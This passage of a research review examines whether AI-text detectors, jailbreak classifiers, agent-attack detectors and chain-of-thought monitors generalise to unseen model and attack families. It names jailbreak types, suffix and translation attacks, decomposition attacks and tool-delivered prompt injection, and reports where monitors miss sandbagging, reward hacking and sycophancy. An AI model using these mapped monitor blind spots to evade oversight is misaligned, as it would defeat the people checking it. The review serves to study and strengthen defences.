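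Other losses can't be explained by a badly placed threshold. Su and colleagues also tested an earlier detector, ImBD, giving it the best possible threshold for each domain, chosen with the test labels. Its accuracy still fell from 92% on familiar sources to between 65% and 78% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. When they retrained it on each new model's text from other domains, accuracy recovered to between 88% and 93%. The READER detector scored between 92% and 97% on the same texts without retraining, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the detector.

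These three generators came from families already represented in the training data, which included Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. ImBD therefore failed on unseen models from familiar families. A test that held out only whole families could miss this failure if the held-out families happened to be easier.

*WAVEDETECT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that treats the probabilities of successive words as a signal and looks for recurring patterns in it. The detector was trained on RAID, a benchmark with texts from 11 models, and had an AUROC of 0.979 on new RAID texts. On a second benchmark, with texts from successive versions of commercial models, its mean AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.82, depending on the line of models.

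The presence of new families explains little of that drop. The detector's 11 training models included GPT-4, yet its AUROC on GPT-4 texts still fell from 0.992 in RAID to 0.801 in the second benchmark. In the second benchmark, it did slightly better on Claude, a family absent from its training data. Other differences between the benchmarks evidently matter more than the model family. Performance also varied little across successive versions of the same model, with standard deviations of at most 0.04.

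Liu and colleagues also trained a version on a smaller part of RAID that excluded texts altered to evade detection. It scored lower than the full version on the RAID test set, which includes altered texts, at 0.836, but beat it by 4 to 6 points on every line of models in the second benchmark. Choosing between the two by RAID score would therefore have favored the version that did worse on the second benchmark.

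The age of the generators may account for some of the remaining differences. MAGE's generators date from 2023 or earlier, so its held-out families are about as old as its training families. RAID's generators are also old, but the second benchmark contains newer ones. The READER detector was trained on text from recent models and held up on text from other recent models. But these studies also differ in detector and dataset, so they can't isolate the effect of age.

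In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) kept the questions the same and changed only the model that generated the answers. They trained five detectors on human and ChatGPT answers from the HC3 dataset, matching the answers' lengths so that the detectors could not use length to identify the author. They then tested the detectors on answers by five open models from the Llama and Qwen families. A detector based on the language model RoBERTa had AUROCs between 0.976 and 0.993 on the new models, compared with at least 0.994 on ChatGPT.

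How serious the loss looks depends on the metric. A detector based on BERT, an older model, had an AUROC of 0.969 on Llama 2 13B and 0.917 on the smallest Qwen model, a difference of about 5 points. At the threshold that catches 95% of the machine-written answers, the detector would wrongly flag 8% of the human answers in the Llama test and 33.5% in the Qwen test.

Baidya and colleagues found that losses in detector performance tended to be larger on models whose text was more like ChatGPT's, as measured by distances between activations. They had expected the opposite. The two Qwen models were closest to ChatGPT and generally caused the largest losses. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but developers shouldn't assume that a detector will work on a new model just because the model's text resembles the detector's training data.

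The largest drops in performance in the study came from changing the dataset. A detector based on DeBERTa, another language model, had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.61 on questions from a second dataset, ELI5, whichever new model wrote the answers. Baidya and colleagues call this domain shift, but the subject matter had barely changed. ELI5 comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and 69% of the questions in HC3 come from the same forum. The detector's average score for human answers, where a high score means "machine", rose from 0.23 on HC3 to 0.85 on ELI5. Differences in how the two datasets were collected and cleaned are a more plausible cause than the topic, although the study did not test this.

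### Line breaks as a giveaway

Even trivial differences of this kind can dominate the results. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten collections of scientific texts from public benchmarks. In three collections of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, formatting is almost enough to identify whether a human or a model wrote the text. A classifier given only the frequency of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes had an AUROC of 0.996 on one of the collections.

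These benchmarks keep the original line wrapping of the human abstracts, typically 76 characters per line, while the models returned each abstract as a single block of text. In two of the collections, every human abstract contains a double space, but only about 2% of the machine-written ones do. These formatting differences provide the same kind of shortcut as the style of models A and B did.

To test whether existing detectors use the shortcut, Voznyuk and Grabovoy re-wrapped machine-written abstracts to match the human ones without changing a word. As a control, they reformatted the same abstracts in the typical machine style. They ran both versions through a public detector that other researchers had trained on HC3. The human-style wrapping reversed 42% to 58% of the detector's correct decisions, beyond those the control reversed. The 20% to 27% reported in the paper's abstract is, according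 to the results section, the drop in the detector's average score (0.20 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1).

The drop in score is the safer measure because the detector had caught only 32% to 44% of the machine-written abstracts to begin with, and those it caught may be unusually sensitive to formatting. Another detector, RADAR, did not share this weakness. Its developers had trained it against a paraphrasing model, and its average score hardly moved.

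A fourth collection has the opposite formatting pattern, with line breaks in about 24% of its machine-written introductions and none of its human-written ones. On this collection, machine-style formatting reversed 42% of the HC3 detector's correct decisions, compared with 8% for human-style formatting. The detector evidently treats line breaks as a sign of a human author even when only the machine-written introductions contain them.

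RoBERTa can use line breaks and repeated spaces as a cue, but DeBERTa discards them before processing the text, so line breaks can't explain DeBERTa's failure on ELI5. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained both detectors on the arXiv abstracts and measured the average of the F1 scores for human and machine text. On new abstracts from the same collections, RoBERTa scored at least 0.995 and DeBERTa scored between 0.69 and 0.77. On four benchmarks without the formatting cue, RoBERTa scored 0.333, the score a detector gets by giving the same answer every time.

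Removing the formatting differences before training raised that 0.333 to 0.652. Across all ten collections, it narrowed the gap between RoBERTa's scores on familiar and unfamiliar collections from 0.32 to 0.22. The gap narrowed mainly because the score on familiar data fell from 0.981 to 0.907. The score on unfamiliar data rose only from 0.662 to 0.692, so the change corrected an inflated test score more than it improved the detector.

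Formatting is also only one of several causes of poor generalisation. Across the ten collections, the strength of the formatting cue did not predict how much worse detectors did on other collections.

A held-out-family test on the arXiv abstracts would probably have missed the problem, because the cue comes from the human abstracts, which stay in the data whichever generator the researchers leave out. Something similar could explain part of the high performance on held-out families in MAGE, where the human texts come from the same ten sources in every round. False positives rise sharply when one of those sources is new to the detector.

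### From authorship to misbehaviour

Detectors of AI-written text may handle new model families unusually well, because text from different language models shares a trait. Baidya and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is how surprising a text is to a language model, and found that the median for answers by ChatGPT and Mistral 7B was only 0.24 to 0.45 times the median for human answers. Perplexity alone, with no training on labelled examples, separated human from machine text with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.93. A detector that relies on a trait like this has a good chance of recognising text from a family it has never seen. Sabotage or deception may have no such trait common to every family.

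MAGE's held-out-family test is also easier than monitoring a new model family, because only the machine-written text is new. A monitor applied to a new family also has to classify new kinds of acceptable output. MAGE's held-out-domain test, which produced many false positives, is closer to that situation.

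## Do jailbreak classifiers catch kinds of attack they were not trained on?

Detectors often catch kinds of attack they were not trained on, but the same detector's recall can vary widely between new attack families. In experiments that leave whole families out of training, recall on the held-out family has ranged from about 2% to 100%. These experiments measure recall better than false positives, because the harmless examples usually come from familiar sources.

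### Five kinds of jailbreak

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) ran a small version of the experiment with about 1,500 jailbreak prompts from two earlier collections. Their best classifier, a BERT model fine-tuned to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, caught an average of 98.3% of the jailbreaks over 30 random splits. They then removed one type of jailbreak at a time from the training data and tested the classifier on that type.

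| Held-out type | Recall |
|---|---|
| Superior model | 100% |
| Sudo mode | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 96% |
| Character role-play | 96% |
| Ethical appeal | 92% |

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the classifier is less likely to catch more distinct strategies. Ethical appeals, which offer the model a moral argument for breaking its rules, are the most unusual type in the collection. The classifier missed 8% of them, compared with 1.7% of jailbreaks in the random splits. In each of the top three types in the table, the attacker pretends to give the model special privileges, so removing one of them left two similar types in the training data.

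The conclusion is plausible, but five results can't establish it. Removing a type of jailbreak also shrinks the training set, and removing a more common type shrinks it more. Role-play is the most common type, so the classifier tested on it had the fewest jailbreaks to learn from, which may explain why it missed 4%. The miss rate for simulated jailbreaking was the same, even though two of the other types are similar to it. Training all five classifiers on the same number of jailbreaks would have separated the effect of how distinct a type is from the effect of training set size.

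The type labels are also approximate. Only a small part of the collection had them, including just ten ethical appeals, so Hawkins and colleagues labeled the rest with other BERT models, which had accuracy above 80%. Some ethical appeals probably stayed in the training data under another label, which would have made the test easier.

### Two near-perfect results

AdvGuard, the system described in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, looks for users who try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions over many queries. When each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, it caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks, and 99.9% in the worst case, with no false alarms.

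The four attack families probably produce similar input for AdvGuard's final classifier. They generate their queries in different ways, but they all send many variations on the same request. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier query in the session if the two are similar enough, so these variations form a growing cluster. The classifier that makes the final decision receives only the pattern of links and their strengths, not the text of the queries.

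Results from another part of the system suggest that the task was easy, so leaving a family out of training would do little harm. Before the classifier runs, a statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high total similarity. This test learns nothing from labelled attacks, yet it caught at least 99.7% of the attacks that the researchers mixed into three collections of conversations, with false-positive rates between 0% and 6.7%.

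The harmless examples in the held-out test seem to have been easy too. When the researchers mixed all four attacks into WildChat conversations, AdvGuard flagged 3.4% of the harmless queries. Harmless queries outnumbered attacks nine to one, so about a quarter of the flagged queries were harmless. In a separate test with single-turn harmless prompts, recall ranged from 91% to 100% depending on the attack and the prompts. AdvGuard did worse in some ordinary tests than on supposedly unfamiliar attacks, which suggests that the held-out test used easier examples.

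Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, report similar success for a defence that isn't a classifier. It strengthens or weakens some of a chatbot's *attention heads*, the components that combine information from different parts of a text, so that the chatbot refuses harmful requests. In one experiment, the researchers trained the defence on only 15 plainly harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, with no jailbreaks. Five models with this defence refused an average of 96.4% of harmful prompts across nine attack types. When the 15 harmful examples included two kinds of jailbreak as well as plain requests, the average was 96.6%.

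One of the nine types is the plain harmful request, so the other eight were new to the defence. Six of those eight use an optimisation procedure to search for text that makes the model comply, so the eight types amount to about three independent families. Average refusal rates were 95.6% to 97.5% for the six optimised types, 94.4% for jailbreaks written by people, and 93.8% for jailbreaks refined by another language model. The lowest refusal rate for any one model and attack type was 84.7%.

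Even without the defence, the models refused between 43% and 87% of the same harmful prompts, or 71% on average. Obidov and colleagues trained AttentionSwitch to reproduce refusals that each model could already give. The models' developers had trained them to refuse, possibly with examples of some of these jailbreaks, so we can't be sure that the attacks were new to the protected models.

The false-positive rate again depended on the choice of harmless examples. After training on plain requests alone, the models answered 98.5% of ordinary instructions helpfully, but they refused 10.3% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about shooting a goal in football, compared with 8.6% without the defence.

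### When every family shares a giveaway

A held-out-family test can't detect a shortcut that works on every family. *Escalate or Close* found such a shortcut in a public collection of website attacks, where attacks from all seven families arrive in the same bare request. A classifier that saw only the outline of each request, without the part containing the attack, separated attacks from real browsing traffic with an AUROC of 1.000.

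The researchers removed this giveaway by placing each attack inside a real request, and the outline-only classifier's AUROC fell to 0.496, about chance. But the way the benchmark encodes its attacks was a second giveaway. A simple detector based on short character sequences caught between 36% and 94% of the attacks in each held-out family, except for one family that it missed almost entirely. Much of this apparent ability to generalise came from the encoding. When the researchers decoded the requests and retrained the detector, that range fell to between 8% and 61%, although the detector still caught 87% to 97% of attacks from known families.

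### One family lost

The family this detector missed was path traversal, in which attackers try to reach files outside a website's public folders. Low recall on a held-out family could just mean that its attacks are hard to recognise. To rule this out, the researchers scored the same path-traversal requests with two versions of each detector, one trained on other path-traversal attacks and one trained without any. The thresholds were meant to flag 5% of harmless requests.

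| Detector | Path traversal in training | Path traversal held out |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 99.8% | 55.4% |
| Laya, a small decision model | 99.3% | 31.1% |
| Character sequences | 97.3% | 2.1% |

The requests are identical, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. The loss was also limited to certain families. On four of the seven, ModernBERT's recall was within two points of Jev's, and Jev was one of the two best models in the study.

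Results also varied between training runs. The researchers trained ModernBERT ten times on the same data, which excluded path traversal. The runs differed only in the random seed or in small numerical effects of the hardware. Every run caught at least 98.4% of attacks from known families, but recall on path traversal ranged from 50% to 81%. Testing only on known families would not have shown this variation. The threshold mattered even more. The run that caught 81% of path traversal attacks at a false-positive rate of 5% caught only 6% when the researchers set the threshold for a rate of 0.1%.

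ModernBERT also made errors with high confidence. It outputs the probability that a request is an attack, which the researchers had adjusted to be accurate for known attack families. Across the ten runs, it gave between 37% and 60% of the held-out path-traversal attacks a probability below 5%. Anyone who used that probability to identify uncertain cases would dismiss these attacks.

### Pretrained detectors that nobody refits

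Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, and Clef, from Cloudflare, answer yes-or-no questions with a probability. The researchers asked them whether each request was an attack, without first training them on labelled attacks. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless requests, both models caught at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family, including path traversal.

This doesn't establish that Jev and Clef generalise better than ModernBERT. Nobody refitted either model, so leaving out a family changed none of their decisions. Their results are ordinary test recall, listed by family, which is still useful because it shows uneven coverage. The attack collection is public, so both models may have originally been trained on attacks from all seven families.

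Comparing the same model before and after training on labelled attacks is more informative. After the researchers trained Laya on the other families, it gave 76% of held-out path traversal attacks a probability below 5% of being an attack. Before that training, it gave none of them a probability that low. Training on known attacks made Laya confidently wrong about most attacks from an unfamiliar family. The untrained version was hardly a better detector, though, since it caught at most 23% of any family at the 5% threshold.

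Researchers can test a pretrained model on attacks published after its release, which it is unlikely to have encountered. The study collected working attacks on nine software flaws that became public after Jev's release, five of which also became public after Clef's. Jev caught all nine, and Clef caught four of its five. The sample is small, so a model that catches only 72% of such attacks would still catch all nine about one time in twenty.

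A classifier can also catch a new attack because it shares superficial features with older ones. The researchers took 62 requests from a larger set of recent attacks and replaced the harmful part of each with an ordinary value, such as a search term or a file name. Jev still flagged 37% of these harmless copies, so it was reacting partly to the unusual form of the requests. Form alone is unlikely to explain why Jev caught all nine newer attacks. If it flagged each one independently with a probability of 37%, it would catch all nine about once in 8,000 attempts.

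### Attacks on AI agents

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and held-out-family tests for ten detectors of attacks on AI agents. They recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Haiku 4.5 using tools to carry out tasks. Some sessions included a tampered tool or malicious instructions in a file. They kept two records of each session. The application record contains the user's prompt, the tool descriptions and the agent's transcript. The other record lists *system calls*, the requests programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to a network.

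The ordinary test used five random splits. The held-out test left each of seven attack families out of training in turn, along with the harmless sessions from the same hosts. It measured false positives on unfamiliar material as well as recall, which few of the other experiments do. King and colleagues averaged the AUROCs of the separate rounds, which avoids the bias of pooling scores from different detectors.

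| Detector | Evidence | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, family held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | Both records | 0.988 | 0.850 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | Both records | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Both records | 0.984 | 0.791 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | System calls only | 0.977 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-235B, not trained | Both records | 0.847 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3-32B, not trained | Both records | 0.831 | 0.723 |

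In the ordinary test, XGBoost did far better than the untrained Qwen3-235B. With a family held out, its lead shrank to two points, less than the standard error of either result. A developer would have to decide whether XGBoost's advantage on known attacks was worth retraining it as new ones appear.

Relying on the ordinary test would also have meant choosing the wrong records for Llama. The version that used both records scored slightly higher on that test, but on held-out families the version with only system calls was 13 points better. Perhaps the application record contains more details peculiar to individual attacks. However, XGBoost and the larger of the trained Qwen models did best with both records even on held-out families.

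The choice of family affects the untrained models slightly more than it affects Jev and Clef, because King and colleagues showed each untrained model 14 labelled examples in its prompt. In the held-out test, none of these examples came from the family under test. Adding examples from other families still raised the AUROC on held-out families by 8 to 21 points when the models had both records. The recorded sessions were new, but the general kinds of attack were already public, so the models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of them.

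### Thresholds for real users

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether thresholds carry over to real users' prompts. They studied four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal activity, on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and twelve attack families. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. Another is a probe trained on the same 1,600 prompts. The harmful prompts come from collections of harmful requests rather than from the twelve families, so the families test both detectors on unfamiliar attacks.

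The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts like those in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat dataset. MTK flagged 12% to 27% of them, depending on the model. Because each threshold was set using only 200 Dolly prompts, chance alone could push the rate above 5%, but rarely above about 9%. The probe also exceeded the 5% target on all four models.

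This is partly because MTK's harmless references and the probe's training data include other prompts from Dolly. New Dolly prompts therefore receive lower scores than real users' prompts, so a threshold based on Dolly prompts is too low for real users. A familiar source can distort a test in this way too, and leaving out an attack family does not reveal it.

Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead brought the false-positive rate close to 5%, but recall fell sharply. The probe's average recall over the twelve families changed as follows.

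| Model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The Dolly threshold had achieved its higher recall by flagging up to a fifth of harmless prompts from real users.

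### High AUROC, low recall

MTK's average AUROC over the twelve families was between 0.912 and 0.962, depending on the model. With the threshold set on ToxicChat, its average recall was between 55% and 74%, and its recall on some families was close to zero.

| Attack family | Model | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added suffix | Llama 3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Added suffix | Llama 2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
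| Translation into Zulu | Llama 2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Evolved templates | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Split requests | Mistral | 0.928 | 12.4% |
| Jailbreaks collected from users | Llama 3 | 0.982 | 93.8% |

MTK scores the attacks in the first five rows higher than most harmless prompts, but most of these attacks still score below the threshold. On Llama 2, its recall on the suffix attack rose from 11% to 100% when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A small error in the threshold can therefore make the detector miss most of an attack family that it would otherwise catch in full.

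All the suffix attacks in the original data contain the same harmful request, so the result might have been specific to that request. Tehabsim and colleagues checked this with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these attacks on Llama 2, 0.7% on Llama 3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Without the suffix, MTK caught 93.5% of the requests on Llama 2 and 96.9% on Llama 3. On those two models, MTK can recognise the harmful requests but usually misses them in an unfamiliar form.

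The problem extends beyond MTK. Of the 16 combinations of detector and model, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but recall below 20%. At a stricter false-positive rate of 1%, none of the four detectors averaged more than 42% recall on any model.

A much cruder detector, which flags prompts that contain improbable text, had an average AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.60. But on three of the four models it caught every suffix attack at a threshold set for 1% false positives. A developer who ranked detectors by average AUROC would discard it, even though it could catch a family of attacks that the others miss.

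### Gaining one family and losing others

When a held-out-family test reveals a gap, the obvious response is to add examples of the missed attack. This can reduce coverage elsewhere. At each layer of the model, MTK ranks all the reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the $k$ nearest harmless ones:

$$r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(j + m_j) = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

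Here $m_j$ is the number of harmful references closer to the prompt than the $j$-th nearest harmless one. With $k = 3$ and no harmful references nearby, the ranks are 1, 2 and 3, so $r = 2$. If two harmful references are closer than any harmless one, the ranks are 3, 4 and 5, so $r = 4$. MTK flags prompts whose values across the layers look unusual. Since every prompt's values depend on the whole bank, new references for one attack can change the scores of prompts from all other attacks.

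Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful references with examples resembling the suffix attack, then reset the threshold. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests.

| Model | Suffix attack, original bank | Suffix attack, suffix examples added | Other 11 families, original bank | Other 11 families, control | Other 11 families, suffix examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
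| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, adding the suffix examples closed the gap completely, but recall on the other families fell by about 6 or 7 points. On Llama 2, recall on the other families fell just as much in the control, so the suffix examples probably did not cause the drop. On Mistral, recall fell by 11 points on the suffix attack itself and from 47% to under 10% on the other families. A developer who adds a missed family to the reference bank therefore needs to test every other family again.

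Even the choice of ordinary references can determine the result. When the researchers redrew the bank of references at random and kept the test prompts fixed, MTK's recall on the suffix attack against Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%.

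## Do monitors that read transcripts work on models they have not seen?

Monitors can work well on the reasoning of an unfamiliar model family, but how well depends heavily on the behaviour they look for. In the most direct test so far, a monitor trained on DeepSeek models' reasoning did about as well on two new families as on DeepSeek models in three of four tasks. In the fourth, its score on one of the new families fell by more than half. Retraining a single model may change the evidence available to a monitor at least as much as switching to a new family does.

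### Trained and prompted monitors

Developers build monitors in two ways. For a *trained monitor*, they collect labelled transcripts and adjust a model's weights until its verdicts match the labels. For a *prompted monitor*, they give a general-purpose language model instructions and a transcript, and ask for a verdict or a suspicion score. Only the trained monitor can learn the kind of shortcut illustrated by models A and B in its weights.

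A prompted monitor can still overfit to familiar models, because developers choose the prompt's wording, any examples in it and the threshold. If they make these choices by testing options on Llama and Qwen transcripts, they tune the monitor to those families. In a held-out-family test, developers have to make all three choices without using transcripts from the held-out family.

The wording of a monitor's prompt alone can decide whether the monitor works. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents under two kinds of attack. In a *decomposition attack*, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. The other is prompt injection, delivered here through the agent's tools. Two of the monitors run on the same model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, and receive the whole conversation so far,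 but one is prompted to judge the intent of all the tasks together and the other to judge only the agent's current action.

| Question in the prompt | AUROC, decomposition attacks | AUROC, prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| Intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| The agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |

The harmless transcripts in the injection test also contain an injected instruction, which the agent ignores, so a monitor that evaluates the whole conversation finds something malicious in every transcript. A developer who chose the monitor's prompt using only decomposition attacks would have picked the one that is nearly useless against injections.

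Adding examples to a monitor's prompt can improve or worsen its performance. King and colleagues found that examples from other attack families improved their prompted detectors. In Pramod and colleagues' decomposition test, a prompt without examples had an AUROC of 0.945, while two related prompts with eight examples each had AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.907. With those two prompts, the monitor gave the maximum score to 31% and 15% of the harmless transcripts, so no usable threshold could keep false positives below 10%.

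Thresholds don't carry over between monitoring models either. With the action prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar AUROCs on decomposition attacks, 0.966 and 0.946. But at a false-positive rate of at most 10%, Luna caught 96% of the attacks and Haiku caught 55%. On a scale from 1 to 10, Haiku flagged 14.5% of the harmless transcripts at a threshold of 9, so only a threshold of 10 met that limit. Haiku's figures come from a quarter of the transcripts, but the 41-point gap is too large for the smaller sample to explain.

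In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a monitor, using 153,581 examples of good and bad behaviour that were relatively easy to construct. They tested whether it would then recognise subtler misbehaviour, such as exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored. It improved mainly on misbehaviour that resembled the training examples. The experiment varied the misbehaviour, so it doesn't show what happens when only the monitored model changes.

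### OwlSight on two new families

Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OwlSight*, did change the monitored model. They trained a Qwen3.5-4B-based monitor on 17,812 queries about 8,796 chains of thought. Each query contains a task, a model's reasoning and a description of a behaviour, and the monitor estimates the probability that the behaviour is present. The description can be specific, such as whether a claim that "leading scientists" favour answer B moved the model toward B, or general, such as whether the model gave in to outside pressure. This lets one monitor cover eleven categories, from sabotage to the correct use of a skill.

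DeepSeek models wrote the reasoning used to train the monitor in all eleven categories. In nine of them, one small model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, wrote all of it. The researchers chose one threshold on validation queries and kept it fixed when they ran the monitor on reasoning by Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash, which come from two other developers and were not used in its training.

Their score multiplies recall by the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly passes:

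$$\text{score} = 100 \times \text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate})$$

A monitor that catches 90% of positive cases and passes 80% of negative ones scores 72. Flagging everything or nothing scores 0. Random flagging scores at most 25, which it reaches by flagging half the cases.

The table gives OwlSight's scores with specific descriptions. *Sycophancy* here means letting a user's opinion or similar pressure sway the answer.

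| Behaviour | Ordinary test | Kimi-K2.6 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use of a skill | 75.9 | 82.1 | 76.0 |
| Sycophancy | 78.5 | 86.1 | 75.5 |
| Use of a given reasoning method | 65.5 | 62.9 | 64.1 |
| Following instructions | 38.8 | 38.1 | 15.4 |

Scores for the first three behaviours hold up on both new families. With general descriptions, the scores for skill use and sycophancy are 6 to 13 points higher on the new families than in the ordinary test. Only the score for instruction following on GLM is much lower, at about 15 with either kind of description, compared with about 39 in the ordinary test.

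That failure may be weak evidence about how well monitors catch misbehaviour. In this task, a positive case is a final answer that obeys every instruction, and the monitor must predict this from the model's reasoning without seeing the answer. The monitor already did this poorly on familiar reasoning. If GLM obeys instructions without discussing them, or discusses them and then breaks one, its reasoning gives little evidence of whether the answer complies.

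The low score could also come from a badly set threshold. A score of 15.4 fits a monitor that catches 16% of the positives and passes 96% of the negatives, but it equally fits one that catches 96% of the positives and passes 16% of the negatives. Either monitor might still rank the cases properly and need only a new threshold. An AUROC for each family would have shown whether this was so, but Yan and colleagues report only the combined score.

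The new-family test also leaves out sabotage, deception and *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The ordinary test provides evidence on some behaviours of this kind, because part of it uses METR's MALT transcripts. The sandbagging cases there come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a family absent from OwlSight's training, and OwlSight scored 96.8 on them with specific descriptions. It scored 18.0, less than random flagging can achieve, on the reward-hacking cases, which come from Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and a DeepSeek model.

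The low score may not be due to the unfamiliar model family. The best of the eight other models in the comparison scored only 43.9 on the same cases, so the cases are hard for all of the models. There is also no separate set of reward-hacking cases from familiar models only, so there is no baseline for measuring how much the score drops on an unfamiliar family.

### Do the two tests match?

Yan and colleagues state that they changed only the model that wrote the reasoning and kept the descriptions, scoring procedure and thresholds fixed. The comparison is less controlled than this suggests, because for reasoning methods the ordinary test gives equal weight to competition mathematics and science questions, while the new-family test pools them. Mathematics supplies 338 of the 492 queries in the ordinary test, so pooling that test too would give mathematics more than twice the weight of science.

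For skill use, even the ordinary test involves a change of model, from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B for the training reasoning to DeepSeek-v4-flash for the test reasoning. That test has only 194 transcripts, and the paper doesn't report how many transcripts Kimi and GLM produced. Differences of a few points in either direction could easily be chance, but a drop from 39 to 15 probably isn't.

Even if the tasks were identical, the cases would differ. Kimi and DeepSeek may give in to pressure on different questions, and Kimi's transcripts may show it more openly. Some of the change in a monitor's score would then reflect how easy the new transcripts are to judge rather than how the monitor was trained.

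Prompted monitors offer a rough check, since nobody trained them for this task on any of these models' reasoning. Yan and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-v4-flash the same information that OwlSight gets and asked each for a yes or no.

| Behaviour | Prompted monitor | Ordinary test | Kimi-K2.6 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use of a skill | GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.5 | 17.7 | 22.0 |
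| Correct use of a skill | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 27.9 | 17.4 | 22.0 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.9 | 4.8 | 20.7 |
| Sycophancy | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 29.1 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| Use of a given reasoning method | GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.8 | 40.8 | 35.8 |
| Use of a given reasoning method | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 30.8 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| Following instructions | GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.1 | 29.4 | 35.8 |
| Following instructions | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 28.8 | 19.0 | 19.6 |

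The prompted monitors' scores change far more than OwlSight's. Luna loses 43 points on skill use when the reasoning comes from Kimi, and DeepSeek-v4-flash gains 49 on sycophancy. Prompted monitors therefore still need to be tested on new families.

Luna got worse on Kimi's sycophancy, while DeepSeek-v4-flash got much better. Both prompted monitors should have moved in the same direction if Kimi's sycophancy were simply easier or harder to recognise, so the result depends on the combination of monitor and monitored model. This is possibly because each prompted monitor has its own tendency to answer yes, which suits some transcripts better than others, and a yes-or-no answer leaves no threshold to adjust. DeepSeek-v4-flash might also be lenient toward reasoning from its own family, but these scores can't establish that.

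Luna improved by 17 points on instruction following on GLM's transcripts, so GLM's reasoning contains usable evidence about whether the answer will comply. At least some of OwlSight's loss on GLM is therefore a failure to transfer. But DeepSeek-v4-flash lost 9 points on the same transcripts, so the evidence is mixed.

OwlSight's base model is another complication because it is a Qwen3.5 model, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is built on the related Qwen3. When Yan and colleagues repeated the training with Llama-3.2-3B as the base, the average score in the ordinary test fell from 69.6 to 62.5, though the Llama model's smaller size could explain the drop. The Llama version scored higher on sabotage (95 to 86) and much lower on jailbreaks (55 to 93).

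### When one model writes all the transcripts

A test may also show less about new models if a single model wrote its transcripts. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, Gemma 4 wrote the agent's side of every decomposition transcript, including the simulated tool output. For the injection transcripts, it continued recorded sessions by 14 other models. The results might therefore depend on quirks in Gemma's writing that any monitor could use or, since Gemma was also the main monitor, on its familiarity with its own writing.

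The design avoids the most obvious shortcut. Gemma wrote the harmful and the harmless transcripts alike, so recognising its style doesn't reveal the label.

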